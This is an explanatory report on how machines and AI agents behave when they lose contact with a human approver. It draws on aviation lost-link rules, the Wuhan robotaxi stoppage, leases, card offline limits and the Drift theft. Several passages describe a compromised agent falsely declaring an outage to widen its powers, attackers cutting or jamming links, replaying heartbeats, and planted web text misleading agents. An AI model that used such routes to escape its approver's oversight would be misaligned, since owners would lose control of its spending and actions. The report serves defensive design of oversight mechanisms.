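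Heartbeats help a machine distinguish a dead link from a slow approver. If they keep arriving while a request goes unanswered, the link works and the delay is with the person or the queue. But a heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. An approval service can keep sending heartbeats after the part that delivers requests to phones has crashed. A better heartbeat follows the same path as a real request, for example by putting a test request through the delivery system each time.

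When the heartbeats stop, the machine can seldom determine the cause, which may be a tunnel, a crashed server, a broken antenna or jamming. According to a document published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, ordinary variation in radio signals and interference can both interrupt a drone's link for too long. Sakakeeny and colleagues compare the loss of a link to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel. The voice breaks up, a few words still get through, and the call isn't clearly over at any moment before it drops.

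Aviation rules avoid the need to diagnose a link failure by treating every kind the same way. *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* (2024), from Sierra Leone's civil aviation authority (SLCAA), defines an interruption as any temporary situation in which the link is unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or unreliable in content. All four count equally, and the link is lost once the interruption outlasts the decision time. This also improves security, because if a drone reacted more leniently to a weak signal than to jamming, an attacker would make the jamming look like a weak signal.

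Even after a system has confirmed that the link is lost, it may wait before starting its lost-link procedure. ASTM (2022), a standard for small drones, uses "link timeout" for this second wait. The time without control is the time taken to confirm the loss plus the link timeout, so an operator who knows only one of these figures will underestimate it.

An attacker may also try to hide an outage by replaying recorded heartbeats, so that the machine acts as if its supervisor were still watching. Each heartbeat therefore needs a fresh number and a cryptographic signature, as an approval does.

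### Five ways to respond

Once the machine has declared the link lost, it can stop, move, return home, carry on or try to repair the fault. Each is an established practice in some settings but depends on conditions that may not hold in others.

| Response | Example | What makes it safe there |
|---|---|---|
| Stop where you are | A software agent waiting to delete a database | Nothing gets worse during the wait |
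| Move to a safe place and stop | A driverless car | It can drive without the link and has somewhere to go |
| Return to base | A small drone | It has a clear route and enough battery |
| Continue under the last clearance | An aircraft whose radio fails | Controllers know what the pilot will do |
| Take scripted recovery steps | A spacecraft | There is nothing nearby to hit and plenty of time |

**Stopping** suits the database deletion from the earlier sections because the deletion can wait. Stopping halfway through a task is riskier. If an agent freezes after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system, it leaves two incomplete sets. Designers have to mark the points where the agent can safely stop, and let it finish or undo the step it has begun before stopping.

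**Moving to a safe place** is the usual plan for driverless cars. In a best-practice document by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group (AVSC, 2023), a car that meets conditions beyond its design limits brings itself to a minimal risk condition and may request remote assistance. Requesting assistance requires a link, but reaching that condition should not. *Automated road transport systems* (DGITM, 2024), a French transport ministry document, requires operators who rely on remote intervention for safety to include it in their safety case. A convincing case would have to cover what happens when nobody can intervene.

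**Returning to base** is built into many small drones. According to the training site Pilot Institute, the drone flies to a preset place at a preset height, which the operator should check before take-off and set above any obstacle in the area. In the US, these drones normally stay below 400 feet, apart from most other aircraft, so a sudden return endangers few people.

A drone that flies home when its link fails needs enough battery for the trip, and the amount depends on the wind. A drone 3 km away that flies at 10 metres per second gets home in five minutes, but a headwind of 5 metres per second doubles that to ten. The operator has to keep enough charge for the return throughout the flight, because the link may fail at the farthest point. The home point can also go out of date. If the drone took off from a boat that has since moved, it may return to open water.

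### Carrying on as cleared

An airliner in cloud can't stop, and an unannounced turn for home could put it in the path of another aircraft. US rules therefore require a pilot whose radio fails to do what controllers already expect. The rule, section 91.185 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *IFR operations*), applies to flights under instrument flight rules, which follow a controller's clearance to fly a given route and altitude.

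If the weather is clear enough to fly by sight, the pilot continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. Otherwise, the pilot follows the route, altitude and timing that the rule prescribes.

- The pilot flies the route in the last clearance. If the controller was steering the aircraft towards a point, the pilot flies straight to it. Without an assigned route, the pilot takes the one the controller said to expect, or failing that, the one in the flight plan.
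- On each part of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the one last assigned, the minimum for that part, and any that the controller said to expect. A pilot assigned 7,000 feet who reaches a stretch with a minimum of 8,000 climbs to 8,000 and comes back down after it.
- If the clearance runs out before the destination, the pilot leaves that point at the time when the controller had said to expect further clearance. If there was no such time, the pilot goes on to a point where an approach begins and descends as close as possible to the estimated arrival time.

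The controller gives that "expect further clearance" time while the radio still works, so that both sides know what will happen if it fails.

The rule works because pilots and controllers both follow it. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, controllers handle traffic on the assumption that a pilot who has lost radio contact is obeying section 91.185. The pilot also sets the aircraft's transponder, which answers radar, to code 7600 to announce the failure. The controller can then keep other aircraft away from the path that both know the pilot should follow.

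The FAA also admits that no rule can cover every case. It expects pilots to use good judgment and lets them depart from the rules in an emergency. A drone that has lost its link has nobody on board to use that judgment, so its procedure has to specify more in advance.

Procedures for large drones borrow heavily from the radio rule. Under 2023 American guidance summarised by Sakakeeny and colleagues, an arriving drone that has lost its link flies to the end of its last clearance, continues to the start of the approach listed in its flight plan, and lands. It transmits 7400, a separate code for lost links. Once a lost link is declared, the drone generally stays on its current route at first, which gives controllers time to clear other traffic.

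A drone that has lost its link is harder for controllers to handle than an airliner that has lost radio contact. They can't tell the drone to move, so they have to move other aircraft, and a busy airport may have little room for that. ICAO's working paper and the NASA researchers therefore both acknowledge that a default procedure may not suit crowded airspace. Controllers also need their own instructions, which the FAA, the US regulator, introduced in *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016).

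### A spacecraft that resets itself

A spacecraft that receives nothing from Earth may have a fault in its own receiver. Carrying on would leave the fault in place, so many spacecraft have a *command-loss timer*, which starts recovery steps after a long silence. NASA's twin STEREO solar observatories reset themselves if they received no command for three days, because a reset can clear a fault that blocks commands. This risk is reasonable in deep space, where a craft is unlikely to hit anything during the few minutes it takes to reboot.

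The recovery step can itself go wrong. *Loss of Contact with STEREO Behind* (Cowing, 2014) gives NASA's account of one case. Two spacecraft were about to pass behind the Sun, where radio noise would cut them off and a timer would reset each one every three days. NASA tested this procedure on one craft without trouble, then on the other, STEREO Behind. On 1 October 2014 the timer reset STEREO Behind on schedule, but its signal came back very faint and soon faded.

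The last data packets suggested two simultaneous failures. The star tracker, which works out the craft's orientation from images of stars, had not found its guide stars, so the craft could not point its antenna at Earth. A backup rotation sensor had switched on, but one of its gyroscopes was giving false readings. If the computer relied on them, it may have fired the thrusters to correct a roll that did not exist, setting the craft spinning with its solar panels turned away from the Sun.

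The test was sensible because it could reveal a fault before the craft went behind the Sun. But the reset restarted working equipment when nobody could intervene quickly. In a test of the same sequence three days earlier, the star tracker had taken 12 minutes to determine the craft's orientation, and on other occasions it had sometimes taken days. A fallback deserves at least as much testing as normal operation, including tests in which a second component fails while it is running.

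Engineers then used the timer deliberately, because they could not be sure that a command would reach the craft. According to a NASA status report (2014), they stopped sending commands for three days from 10 October so that the timer would reset the craft to a known state. It took 22 months to regain a signal, as SpaceWar's *NASA Establishes Contact With STEREO Mission* reported, and the craft never returned to service.

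### When the link comes back

The end of an outage needs a procedure too. In the scheme that Sakakeeny and colleagues describe, a drone's lost-link event ends only after the signal has returned and the remote pilot and controllers have agreed on how to bring the drone back to its planned route. They need to agree because the controllers have moved other traffic to suit the fallback.

After reconnecting, a software agent may find a queue of half-finished steps and an approval that its owner sent two hours earlier. The enforcement point should reject that approval if it has expired. If a whole fleet reconnects at once, its requests can overload the newly recovered service, so each machine should wait a random time before sending requests.

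### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis stopped in traffic across Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said 100 or more cars had stopped. Baidu had over 1,000 cars in the city.

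Some of the robotaxis stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. heise online's *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan* reported that video showed rear-end collisions, although police said nobody was hurt. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into traffic and called the police.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one of them, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Customer service did not answer. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". A trip that usually takes 20 minutes lasted nearly two hours.

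In a brief statement, the police confirmed that cars had stopped in the road and could not move. They said a system failure was the probable cause, pending investigation. "System failure" could mean a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's servers or in the mobile network between them.

The evidence for a lost link is suggestive but indirect. Besides the message in Lu's car, there is an account in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) of a customer service worker telling another passenger that the network had failed, although the screen in that passenger's car had shown an abnormality in the driving system. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to the connection between the cars and Baidu's central system more than to the driving software. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that a lost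 cloud connection triggered a "minimum risk" rule that stopped the cars where they were, but gives no source for this.

An official at the city's transport bureau promised on 2 April that the findings would become public. FintecDaily reported in September that the cause and the repairs were still undisclosed, so a lost link is still the most likely explanation but remains unconfirmed.

Lu also said that his car left the main carriageway once its emergency call system responded. If he was right, the car could still drive and could have reached a safer place. It may have been waiting for an instruction or a connection. His account covers one car out of at least 100, but it is consistent with the fleet having stopped because it was programmed to.

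### Why a live lane is not a safe state

Designers presumably make cars stop in their lane because a stopped car cannot steer into anything. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily defended the Wuhan stops as a deliberate safety mechanism. But other traffic can still hit a stopped car. If, for example, 1,200 vehicles an hour approach it and each has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting it, the chance of a collision over half an hour is about 6%. With 100 cars stopped under the same conditions, the expected number of collisions is six.

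Stopping in lane can be the least bad choice for a car that has lost its cameras or its steering. A car that has lost only its link still has both, and Zhu said the Wuhan cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. On an elevated road without a shoulder, a car may have to drive on slowly for several minutes before it can pull over. If it can't do that without its cloud connection, the connection is as essential to safety as the steering, and the design was unsafe before the outage began.

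A fallback that seems acceptable for one car may not work for a fleet. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) uses the term "correlated failure" for every vehicle failing in the same way at the same time. If ten crews each needed 15 minutes per car, clearing 100 cars would take two and a half hours, even without the resulting traffic jams. Designers should therefore assume that the whole fleet will use the fallback at once, and check that there are enough places to stop.

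### China's response

Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan the next day. In late April, The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, said China had stopped issuing new licences for autonomous cars. Companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or enter new cities. Three national agencies had also called in officials from cities with robotaxis and asked local governments to review their safety arrangements. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Licensing has since restarted in some cities, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

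Regulators finished the draft of a new national standard in June. According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the standard allows remote assistance for Level 4 cars, which drive themselves without needing a person to take over, but does not let them depend on it for driving. If communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the car must handle the situation with its own systems, for example by making a safe stop.

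The Chinese government released the standard in August, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). TechNode lists remote assistance among the subjects of the final text. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that manufacturers will have to submit documents identifying each system's risks and the remedies for them. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in June that models with existing approval would have until August 2028 to comply.

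Much depends on what inspectors accept as a safe stop. If they let a company count a halt in the middle lane as a minimal risk condition, its fleet could comply and still repeat the Wuhan stoppage. An inspector could test this by disconnecting a car on a ring road and seeing where it stops.

Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler traffic. On 18 August it updated its terms of service, which now list network failure, loss of communication, hacking and power cuts as known risks. Passengers accept these risks by ordering a ride, but drivers behind a stopped car have not agreed to the terms.

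### Robots that need the cloud

Many household devices depend on a distant server for functions that they could perform locally. When Amazon Web Services had a major outage in October 2025, some owners of Eight Sleep's heated and adjustable beds could not change the temperature or lower a raised mattress, because the controls ran through the cloud. Eight Sleep then added direct Bluetooth control. When an Amazon outage in 2020 stopped iRobot's app from working, owners could still start their robot vacuums with the button on top.

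When a machine depends on its maker's servers, the maker's closure causes a permanent outage. The American company Embodied sold Moxie, a companion robot for children that cost about $800 and held conversations through language models in the cloud. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing after a funding round fell through, and that the robots would soon stop working. Moxie failed closed, since a silent robot is physically safe, but its owners lost almost everything they had paid for, and some children lost something they treated as a friend. Embodied later released software that let technically skilled owners run a replacement server at home.

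If a link fails because the company running the server has closed, waiting for the connection to return will not work. A maker can protect its customers by keeping basic functions on the device and by arranging in advance for the server software to become public if the company closes. Businesses that route every approval through an outside service face the same risk. If that service shuts down, their agents will fail closed permanently unless another approver can take over.

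Functions that run locally can be dangerous if the restrictions on them are stored only in the cloud. Suppose a cleaning robot stores its cleaning program on board but downloads the list of rooms it must not enter. During an outage, it could enter those rooms. The restrictions must remain in force for as long as the machine can act.

### When cutting the link pays

An attacker who can't forge an approval may still be able to cut a cable, jam a radio or flood a server with traffic. Suppose a company lets its AI agent pay any bill up to $50 without approval. To keep suppliers happy during outages, the company raises the limit to $50,000 when the approver has been unreachable for an hour. Someone could then get a fraudulent invoice paid without the approver's signature by blocking the link for an hour.

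Let *N* be the set of actions that the agent may take without asking while the link works, and *F* the set that it may take without asking during an outage. Cutting the link gives an attacker every action that is in *F* but outside *N*. The attacker gains no new actions if

*F* ⊆ *N*

which means that an outage never allows more than normal operation does. A car's move to the hard shoulder meets this condition if the car may always pull over without asking. So does a US weapons directive under which certain weapons that lose contact may not select new targets.

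Aviation's radio rule slightly violates the condition, because a pilot who loses radio contact may eventually descend and land without the usual clearance. But if someone jams the radio, the aircraft still lands where it was already going, and the controllers expect it. A fallback can therefore allow an extra action if that action is useless to an attacker. A drone's return to base is riskier, because a thief who knows the landing place can cut the link and wait there.

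The agent itself may be compromised. If it can declare an outage, it will then do so whenever that widens its powers. The enforcement point must therefore monitor the link to the approver directly and ignore the agent's reports about it.

The objection to a strict fallback is that it makes a different attack more attractive. If agents stop whenever the link fails, an attacker can shut down the service by cutting the link, perhaps to extort money or block a road. If a fleet's cars stop in their lanes when disconnected, an attacker could jam a city's traffic without compromising any of the cars.

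The choice depends on what each attack costs the victim. Suppose the payment company has 12 accidental outages a year and one deliberate one, and the payment delays from each cost it $200. A strict fallback then costs $2,600 a year. The permissive fallback avoids these delays but exposes the company to a theft of $50,000, so it costs more than the strict one if such a theft happens more often than once in 19 years. That is quite likely once criminals learn of the rule. If the company raised the limit only to $1,000 for the whole outage, the permissive fallback would cost less unless thieves succeeded more than 2.6 times a year.

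Unauthorized action is a greater danger than loss of service when the action is valuable to an attacker and hard to reverse, and waiting does little harm. This is true of most payments, deletions and releases of confidential data. Loss of service is more dangerous when people depend on the machine from minute to minute, as they do with an aircraft in flight, a car in a live lane or a ventilator. Such a machine has to keep working, but it needs only the few actions that keep people safe.

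Operators can also make the link less likely to fail. If each of two independent networks is down 1% of the time, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for one alone. But if both lead to the same approval server, and that server is down 0.2% of the time, the machine can't get approval for about 18 hours a year. A second mobile network would protect a car against a jammed frequency or a failed mast, but not against a central system failure like the one Zhu suspected in Wuhan.

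## Can permission be given in advance?

An agent that loses its link to the approver can keep working only under permission it already holds. The approver must decide in advance what the agent may do and for how long, without knowing what will happen during the outage.

### How a lease works

In 1989, Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced leases for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless renewed. Without leases, one crashed computer could have blocked changes to a file indefinitely.

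Suppose an AI agent pays suppliers' bills under a 10-minute lease that it renews every 2 minutes. If the link to the approver fails just before a renewal, the lease still has 8 minutes left, so the agent can keep working through any outage of up to 8 minutes, provided it keeps trying to renew. Now suppose an attacker has taken over the agent, and the link fails just after a renewal. If the owner withdraws permission immediately afterwards, the enforcement point never receives the withdrawal because it is on the agent's side of the broken link. The agent may then go on paying bills for up to 10 minutes.

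If *L* is the length of the lease and *R* is the time between renewals, then

longest outage the agent is sure to survive = *L* − *R*

longest time it can act after a withdrawal = *L*

Renewing more often helps a little, because it brings the first figure closer to the second. Otherwise the two rise and fall together, so a designer who wants more resilience has to accept more exposure. The table assumes a renewal every 2 minutes, exponentially distributed outage durations with a mean of 5 minutes, and an agent that can spend $100 a minute.

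| Length of lease | Outages that stop the agent, at most | Possible loss after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 67% | $400 |
| 10 minutes | 20% | $1,000 |
| 30 minutes | 0.4% | $3,000 |
| 60 minutes | Less than 0.001% | $6,000 |

Extending the permission from 10 minutes to 30 prevents most of the remaining interruptions, but extending it from 30 to 60 doubles the possible loss and prevents almost no more. Very long outages are more common in practice than this distribution predicts, so a company should use its own outage records to choose the length.

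A lease meets the previous section's condition that an outage should never give the agent new powers. But the agent keeps its existing powers until the lease expires, so an attacker who controls it has a reason to cut the link as soon as the owner becomes suspicious. The designer should therefore plan for the agent to keep those powers for the full 10 minutes, even if accidental outages rarely coincide with a withdrawal of permission.

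The time limit also gives the owner a certainty that an open-ended permission does not. Ten minutes after the last renewal, the owner knows that the permission has ended, even without hearing from the agent, and can safely give the work to another agent.

### When the clocks disagree

These figures assume that both sides measure time correctly. If the lease ends at 12:10 and the enforcement point's clock is two minutes slow, the agent can act until 12:12. If the clock is two minutes fast, the lease ends at 12:08 and the agent can keep acting through only 6 minutes of an outage.

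An error of that size is plausible for a machine that has been offline for a while. An ordinary quartz clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million loses about 4 seconds a day and more than 2 minutes a month. Over a 10-minute lease it loses only 0.03 seconds, so a lease that lasts for a set duration is safer than one that expires at a set time of day. The enforcement point should start its timer when it sends the renewal request, because starting it when the answer arrives would extend the lease by the time the answer spent in transit.

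If the lease must expire at a time of day and the two sides' clocks may differ by up to ε, the enforcement point can stop the agent ε early. The exposure then stays within *L*, but the agent may lose up to 2ε of working time, because the enforcement point's clock may already be fast by ε. With a 10-minute lease, 2-minute renewals and clocks that may differ by up to 2 minutes, the longest outage the agent is sure to survive falls from 8 minutes to 4.

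An attacker who can set the clock back can extend a lease for as long as they like. The agent must therefore have no control over the clock, and the enforcement point should use a timer that only runs forwards.

### Permission to reach a point on the track

Trains can avoid most of the problems with clocks because their permission ends at a place. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), a control centre radios each train a *movement authority*, which allows it to run as far as a stated point. An onboard computer works out when the train has to brake to stop there, and applies the brakes if the driver does not.

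Suppose a train travelling at 200 km/h has authority to go another 6 km when its radio fails. If it slows by half a metre per second every second, it needs about 3.1 km to stop. It can hold its speed for another 52 seconds and then has to brake. If contact returns in time, the centre extends the authority and the train may not have to slow down.

A train can safely keep running without contact because the signalling system has reserved that stretch of track for it and keeps other trains out. An agent's permission can work the same way if the approver sets aside what the agent needs. For example, a company that moves $2,000 into a separate account for its agent knows that no other payment will use that money, however long the outage lasts.

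Even on reserved track, a train can hit a lorry that breaks down on a level crossing after the centre has granted the authority. The centre would normally send an emergency stop order, but the order cannot arrive without radio. ETCS therefore times how long the train has gone without a valid message. Each railway sets the limit and chooses whether reaching it triggers an emergency stop, ordinary braking or nothing.

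At 200 km/h, a train travels 1.1 km before it reacts to lost radio contact if the limit is 20 seconds, and 3.3 km if it is 60 seconds. With a short limit, trains stop wherever radio coverage has a gap. If a railway sets no values, ETCS defaults to an unlimited time and no reaction, so the train relies only on the end of its movement authority.

In ETCS, the centre can also ask a train to accept a shorter authority so that part of its route can be given to another train. The train's computer accepts only if the train can still stop in time, and the track stays reserved until the centre receives that acceptance. An approver who withdraws an AI agent's permission should likewise treat it as still in force until the enforcement point confirms the withdrawal or the lease runs out.

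### Cards that approve small payments by themselves

A payment card can cap the possible loss directly. The card's chip and a payment terminal can approve a payment without contacting the bank, for instance on a plane. The terminal has a *floor limit*, an amount above which it must get the bank's approval. It also sends a random selection of smaller payments to the bank, so a thief cannot rely on staying below the limit.

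The card counts the payments made since it last reached the bank, and the bank sets two limits on that count. Above the lower limit, the terminal should contact the bank if it can. Above the upper limit, the terminal refuses the payment if it cannot connect. The bank can therefore request contact early, when a missed connection does no harm, and require it only later. Many cards also keep a running total of the money spent.

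European rules set similar limits on contactless payments made without a PIN or other strong check of the customer's identity. Each payment can be at most €50. The bank must also require a check before the payments since the last check exceed its chosen limit, which is either €150 in total or five payments. A thief with a stolen card can therefore take at most €150 under the first option and €250 under the second.

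Such limits work only if the thief cannot reset them. Some early chip cards used a fixed signature to prove they were genuine, and criminals could copy it onto their own chip that ignored the counters. A terminal that was offline from the bank could not tell the copy from the real card. An AI agent that stores its own spending total has the same flaw.

If the bank's computers fail, the card network can approve or decline payments on its behalf, a service known as *stand-in processing*. The bank gives the network its rules in advance, such as a maximum amount per card, and receives a list of the approved payments afterwards. Unlike a disconnected terminal, the network handles payments from many shops and can add them up.

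A cap on each card does not cap the bank's total loss, though. This matters little for thefts of individual cards, which are mostly unrelated. It matters more when 1,000 copies of one AI agent may each spend $500 during an outage, because the same planted text could mislead all of them and lose $500,000. A shared counter would prevent this, but the agents would need a connection to reach it. The company could instead divide a total of $20,000 beforehand into $20 for each agent. This caps the total loss at $20,000, but an agent with an urgent $100 bill has to wait even if the other 999 have spent nothing.

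### Revocation or expiry?

Website security provides the clearest evidence of what happens when a system relies on revoking permissions. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that a cryptographic key belongs to that website. If someone steals the key, the authority revokes the certificate.

Revocation works only if the browser receives notice of it. For years, browsers checked with the authority whether a certificate was still good, but most accepted the certificate if no answer came, because the authorities' servers were sometimes slow or down and the login pages of hotel networks often blocked the check. If browsers had rejected every certificate they couldn't check, large parts of the web would have become unreachable whenever an authority had an outage.

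But someone who uses a stolen certificate to impersonate a bank usually controls part of the network between the customer and the bank, and can block the browser's question. The check therefore worked except during an attack. Adam Langley, an engineer at Google, compared it in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash. Google's Chrome browser dropped most of these online checks that year and began delivering a short list of important revocations with its updates.

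The industry has since turned to expiry, which needs no message. Until March 2026, a certificate could last 398 days. The limit is now 200 days and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, also offers one that lasts 160 hours, just under a week. Industry rules let authorities leave revocation information out of such short-lived certificates.

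The lease formulas apply here as well. A site that renews a 160-hour certificate every 72 hours can survive an 88-hour outage at the authority that issues it. With a 47-day certificate renewed every 30 days, the site can survive a 17-day outage, but a thief can use a stolen key for up to 47 days.

An approval system needs both revocation and expiry. While the link works, the enforcement point can apply a revocation within seconds. If a revocation is blocked, expiry limits how long the permission can still do harm.

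Each renewal also needs a fresh decision. A thief who has copied a website's key still has to show control of the website to get the next certificate. If an approval service renews an AI agent's lease whenever the agent asks, renewal shows only that the link between them works. The service should at least check that the owner has not withdrawn permission and that the agent's recent actions fit its task.

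### Weapons that lose contact

Military planners face the same choice with much higher stakes, because an enemy will try to jam the link. The US rule on weapons that lose contact, mentioned in the previous section, comes from an older version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It applied to semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. If communications failed or degraded, these weapons were not to "autonomously select and engage" any target that an authorized operator had not already chosen.

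The rule let a weapon finish an action that a person had approved, and some weapons can do this. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that destroys itself on impact, could pursue a selected target after losing their link to the operator, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), no longer contains that sentence. The practical change may be small, because the directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, whether or not the link works. A weapon designed to choose its own targets once its link failed would have an autonomous mode and, outside a few mostly defensive categories, would need the consent of three senior officials before development and again before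 use. The 2012 version also allowed senior officials to approve weapons that fell outside its rule. Designers no longer have an explicit instruction about lost contact, but the new text lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure they must plan for.

The 2023 text adds a limit on place. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. A weapon that has lost contact can't get that input, so it must stop. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the earlier version limited only time. He concludes that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and area.

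The second limit matters because a drone with only a time limit can still cover a very large area. At 100 km/h for 30 minutes, it can reach any point within 50 km, a circle of about 7,900 square kilometres. The directive leaves the figures for both limits to commanders.

The wording may change again. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security described the update as pending in July, and the deadline passed in early September. Public reporting up to early December gave no sign that the department had issued the update, though it may have done so without announcing it.

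A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require a way for operators to intervene or end an attack. A remote operator cannot use this control while an enemy is jamming the link, so it does not replace limits on time and area.

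### Shopping while the user is away

The same problem arises in more ordinary settings when AI agents buy things. A user who wants concert tickets, for example, may be asleep when they go on sale. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 partly for such purchases. If the user is present, they sign the exact contents of the shopping cart, much as they would approve a single action in the schemes described earlier. If they expect to be away, they sign an *intent mandate* in advance, setting out what the agent may buy.

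For example, a user asks for two tickets to a certain concert at no more than $200 in total. The agent puts the request into a standard form, called a mandate, which can name the permitted merchants and products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry time. The user checks the mandate and signs it with a key on their device. When the tickets go on sale, the agent presents the signed mandate with the merchant's offer. A merchant who is unsure whether the offer fits the mandate can require the user to confirm the purchase. The card network can also see from the payment record that an agent made the purchase and whether the user was present.

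The signature prevents the agent from rewriting the user's limits and helps settle later disputes about what the user allowed. A merchant or payment provider still has to enforce those limits by comparing the purchase with the mandate, which is easy for a ceiling of $200 and hard for a phrase such as "good seats". A single service also has to record each use of the mandate, because otherwise an agent could spend $400 by presenting the same $200 mandate to two merchants.

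Even a perfectly enforced mandate leaves the agent some freedom. Text planted on a web page could cause it to pay $200 for seats behind a pillar when better ones cost $120. The user can reduce this risk by signing a narrower mandate, but that makes it more likely that nothing on sale will match.

### The Drift theft

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain. They used permissions that two of Drift's approvers had signed in advance without understanding them.

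Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could approve an administrative change, which took effect at once because Drift had set no time lock (a compulsory wait). An ordinary Solana transaction expires about 90 seconds after signing, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. But Solana also offers a "durable nonce", a stored value that keeps a signed transaction valid until someone changes the value. This helps people who sign on an offline device, but it also lets whoever holds the signed transaction decide when to submit it.

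Crowell & Moring report that the thieves began meeting Drift's staff in person in autumn 2025. They posed as a trading firm, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift later attributed the operation to a group linked to the North Korean state.

BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by a security company, reconstructs the final days from blockchain records and Drift's timeline. By 23 March, two council members had signed transactions tied to durable nonces. On 27 March, Drift replaced a council member, and the new configuration made those signatures worthless. By 30 March, the thieves again had the two approvals they needed. BlockSec suggests that the membership change may have helped them, because signers expect unusual administrative requests at such a time.

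On 1 April, the thieves waited until about a minute after Drift made a routine test withdrawal, then submitted two signed transactions seconds apart. These gave them administrative control. They made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token of their own as security for loans, inflated its price, and relaxed the limits on withdrawals. They then took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

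BlockSec, writing two days after the theft and before Drift had given a full account, says that nobody stole the signers' keys. Crowell & Moring describes malicious code on devices as the first stage of the attack, so there is some doubt about how the thieves obtained the signatures. Both firms say that the signers did not know what they were approving, that the signatures did not expire, and that nothing delayed the transfer of control.

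A 90-second expiry would have forced the thieves to use each signature almost immediately, so they could not have collected approvals and waited for a good moment. It might not have prevented the theft, because they could still have taken control by deceiving two signers in quick succession. A short lease on administrative powers would not have been enough either, because the thieves removed nearly $24 million a minute and could have taken most of the money in 10 minutes. Drift's withdrawal limits would have slowed them, but the stolen permission included the power to change those limits.

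Replacing the council member shows a useful way to cancel permissions in bulk. If every permission carries the number of the current configuration, changing that number voids all the old permissions, including any the owner doesn't know about. Drift's change did this by accident five days before the theft, but it could not prevent the same deception from working again.

### Which limits does advance permission need?

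Each of these systems limits advance permission in a different way, and an AI agent that can spend money needs all of these limits. The table shows how they might apply to the agent that pays suppliers.

| Limit | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only bills from 12 named suppliers | The agent pays an attacker |
| Amount | $500 a payment and $2,000 in total | One payment empties the account |
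| Count | Ten payments | Many small payments escape notice |
| Expiry | 10 minutes after the last renewal | An old permission works months later |
| Cancellation | The owner can withdraw it at any time | The owner sees the theft but has to wait for the expiry |

If the agent can make at most *n* payments of up to *a* each, and can spend at most *A* in total, the largest possible loss is the smaller of *n* × *a* and *A*. In the example, ten payments of $500 would come to $5,000, so the $2,000 limit on the total caps the loss. The limit on the number of payments is still useful because it stops the agent from making hundreds of $5 payments that someone would later have to trace and reverse.

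The $2,000 limit must not reset automatically with each renewal. If it did, an agent that renews its lease every 2 minutes could spend $60,000 an hour. A bank can safely reset a card's counters when the card connects, because the bank then sees the payments and can refuse the next one. An approval service should reset the limit only after it has checked what the agent spent.

The permission must also exclude the power to change its own limits, which was used to undo Drift's withdrawal caps. An agent that may pay suppliers should not be able to add a supplier to the approved list, raise its total allowance or create a second agent with a new allowance. Those changes need separate approval at the time they are made.

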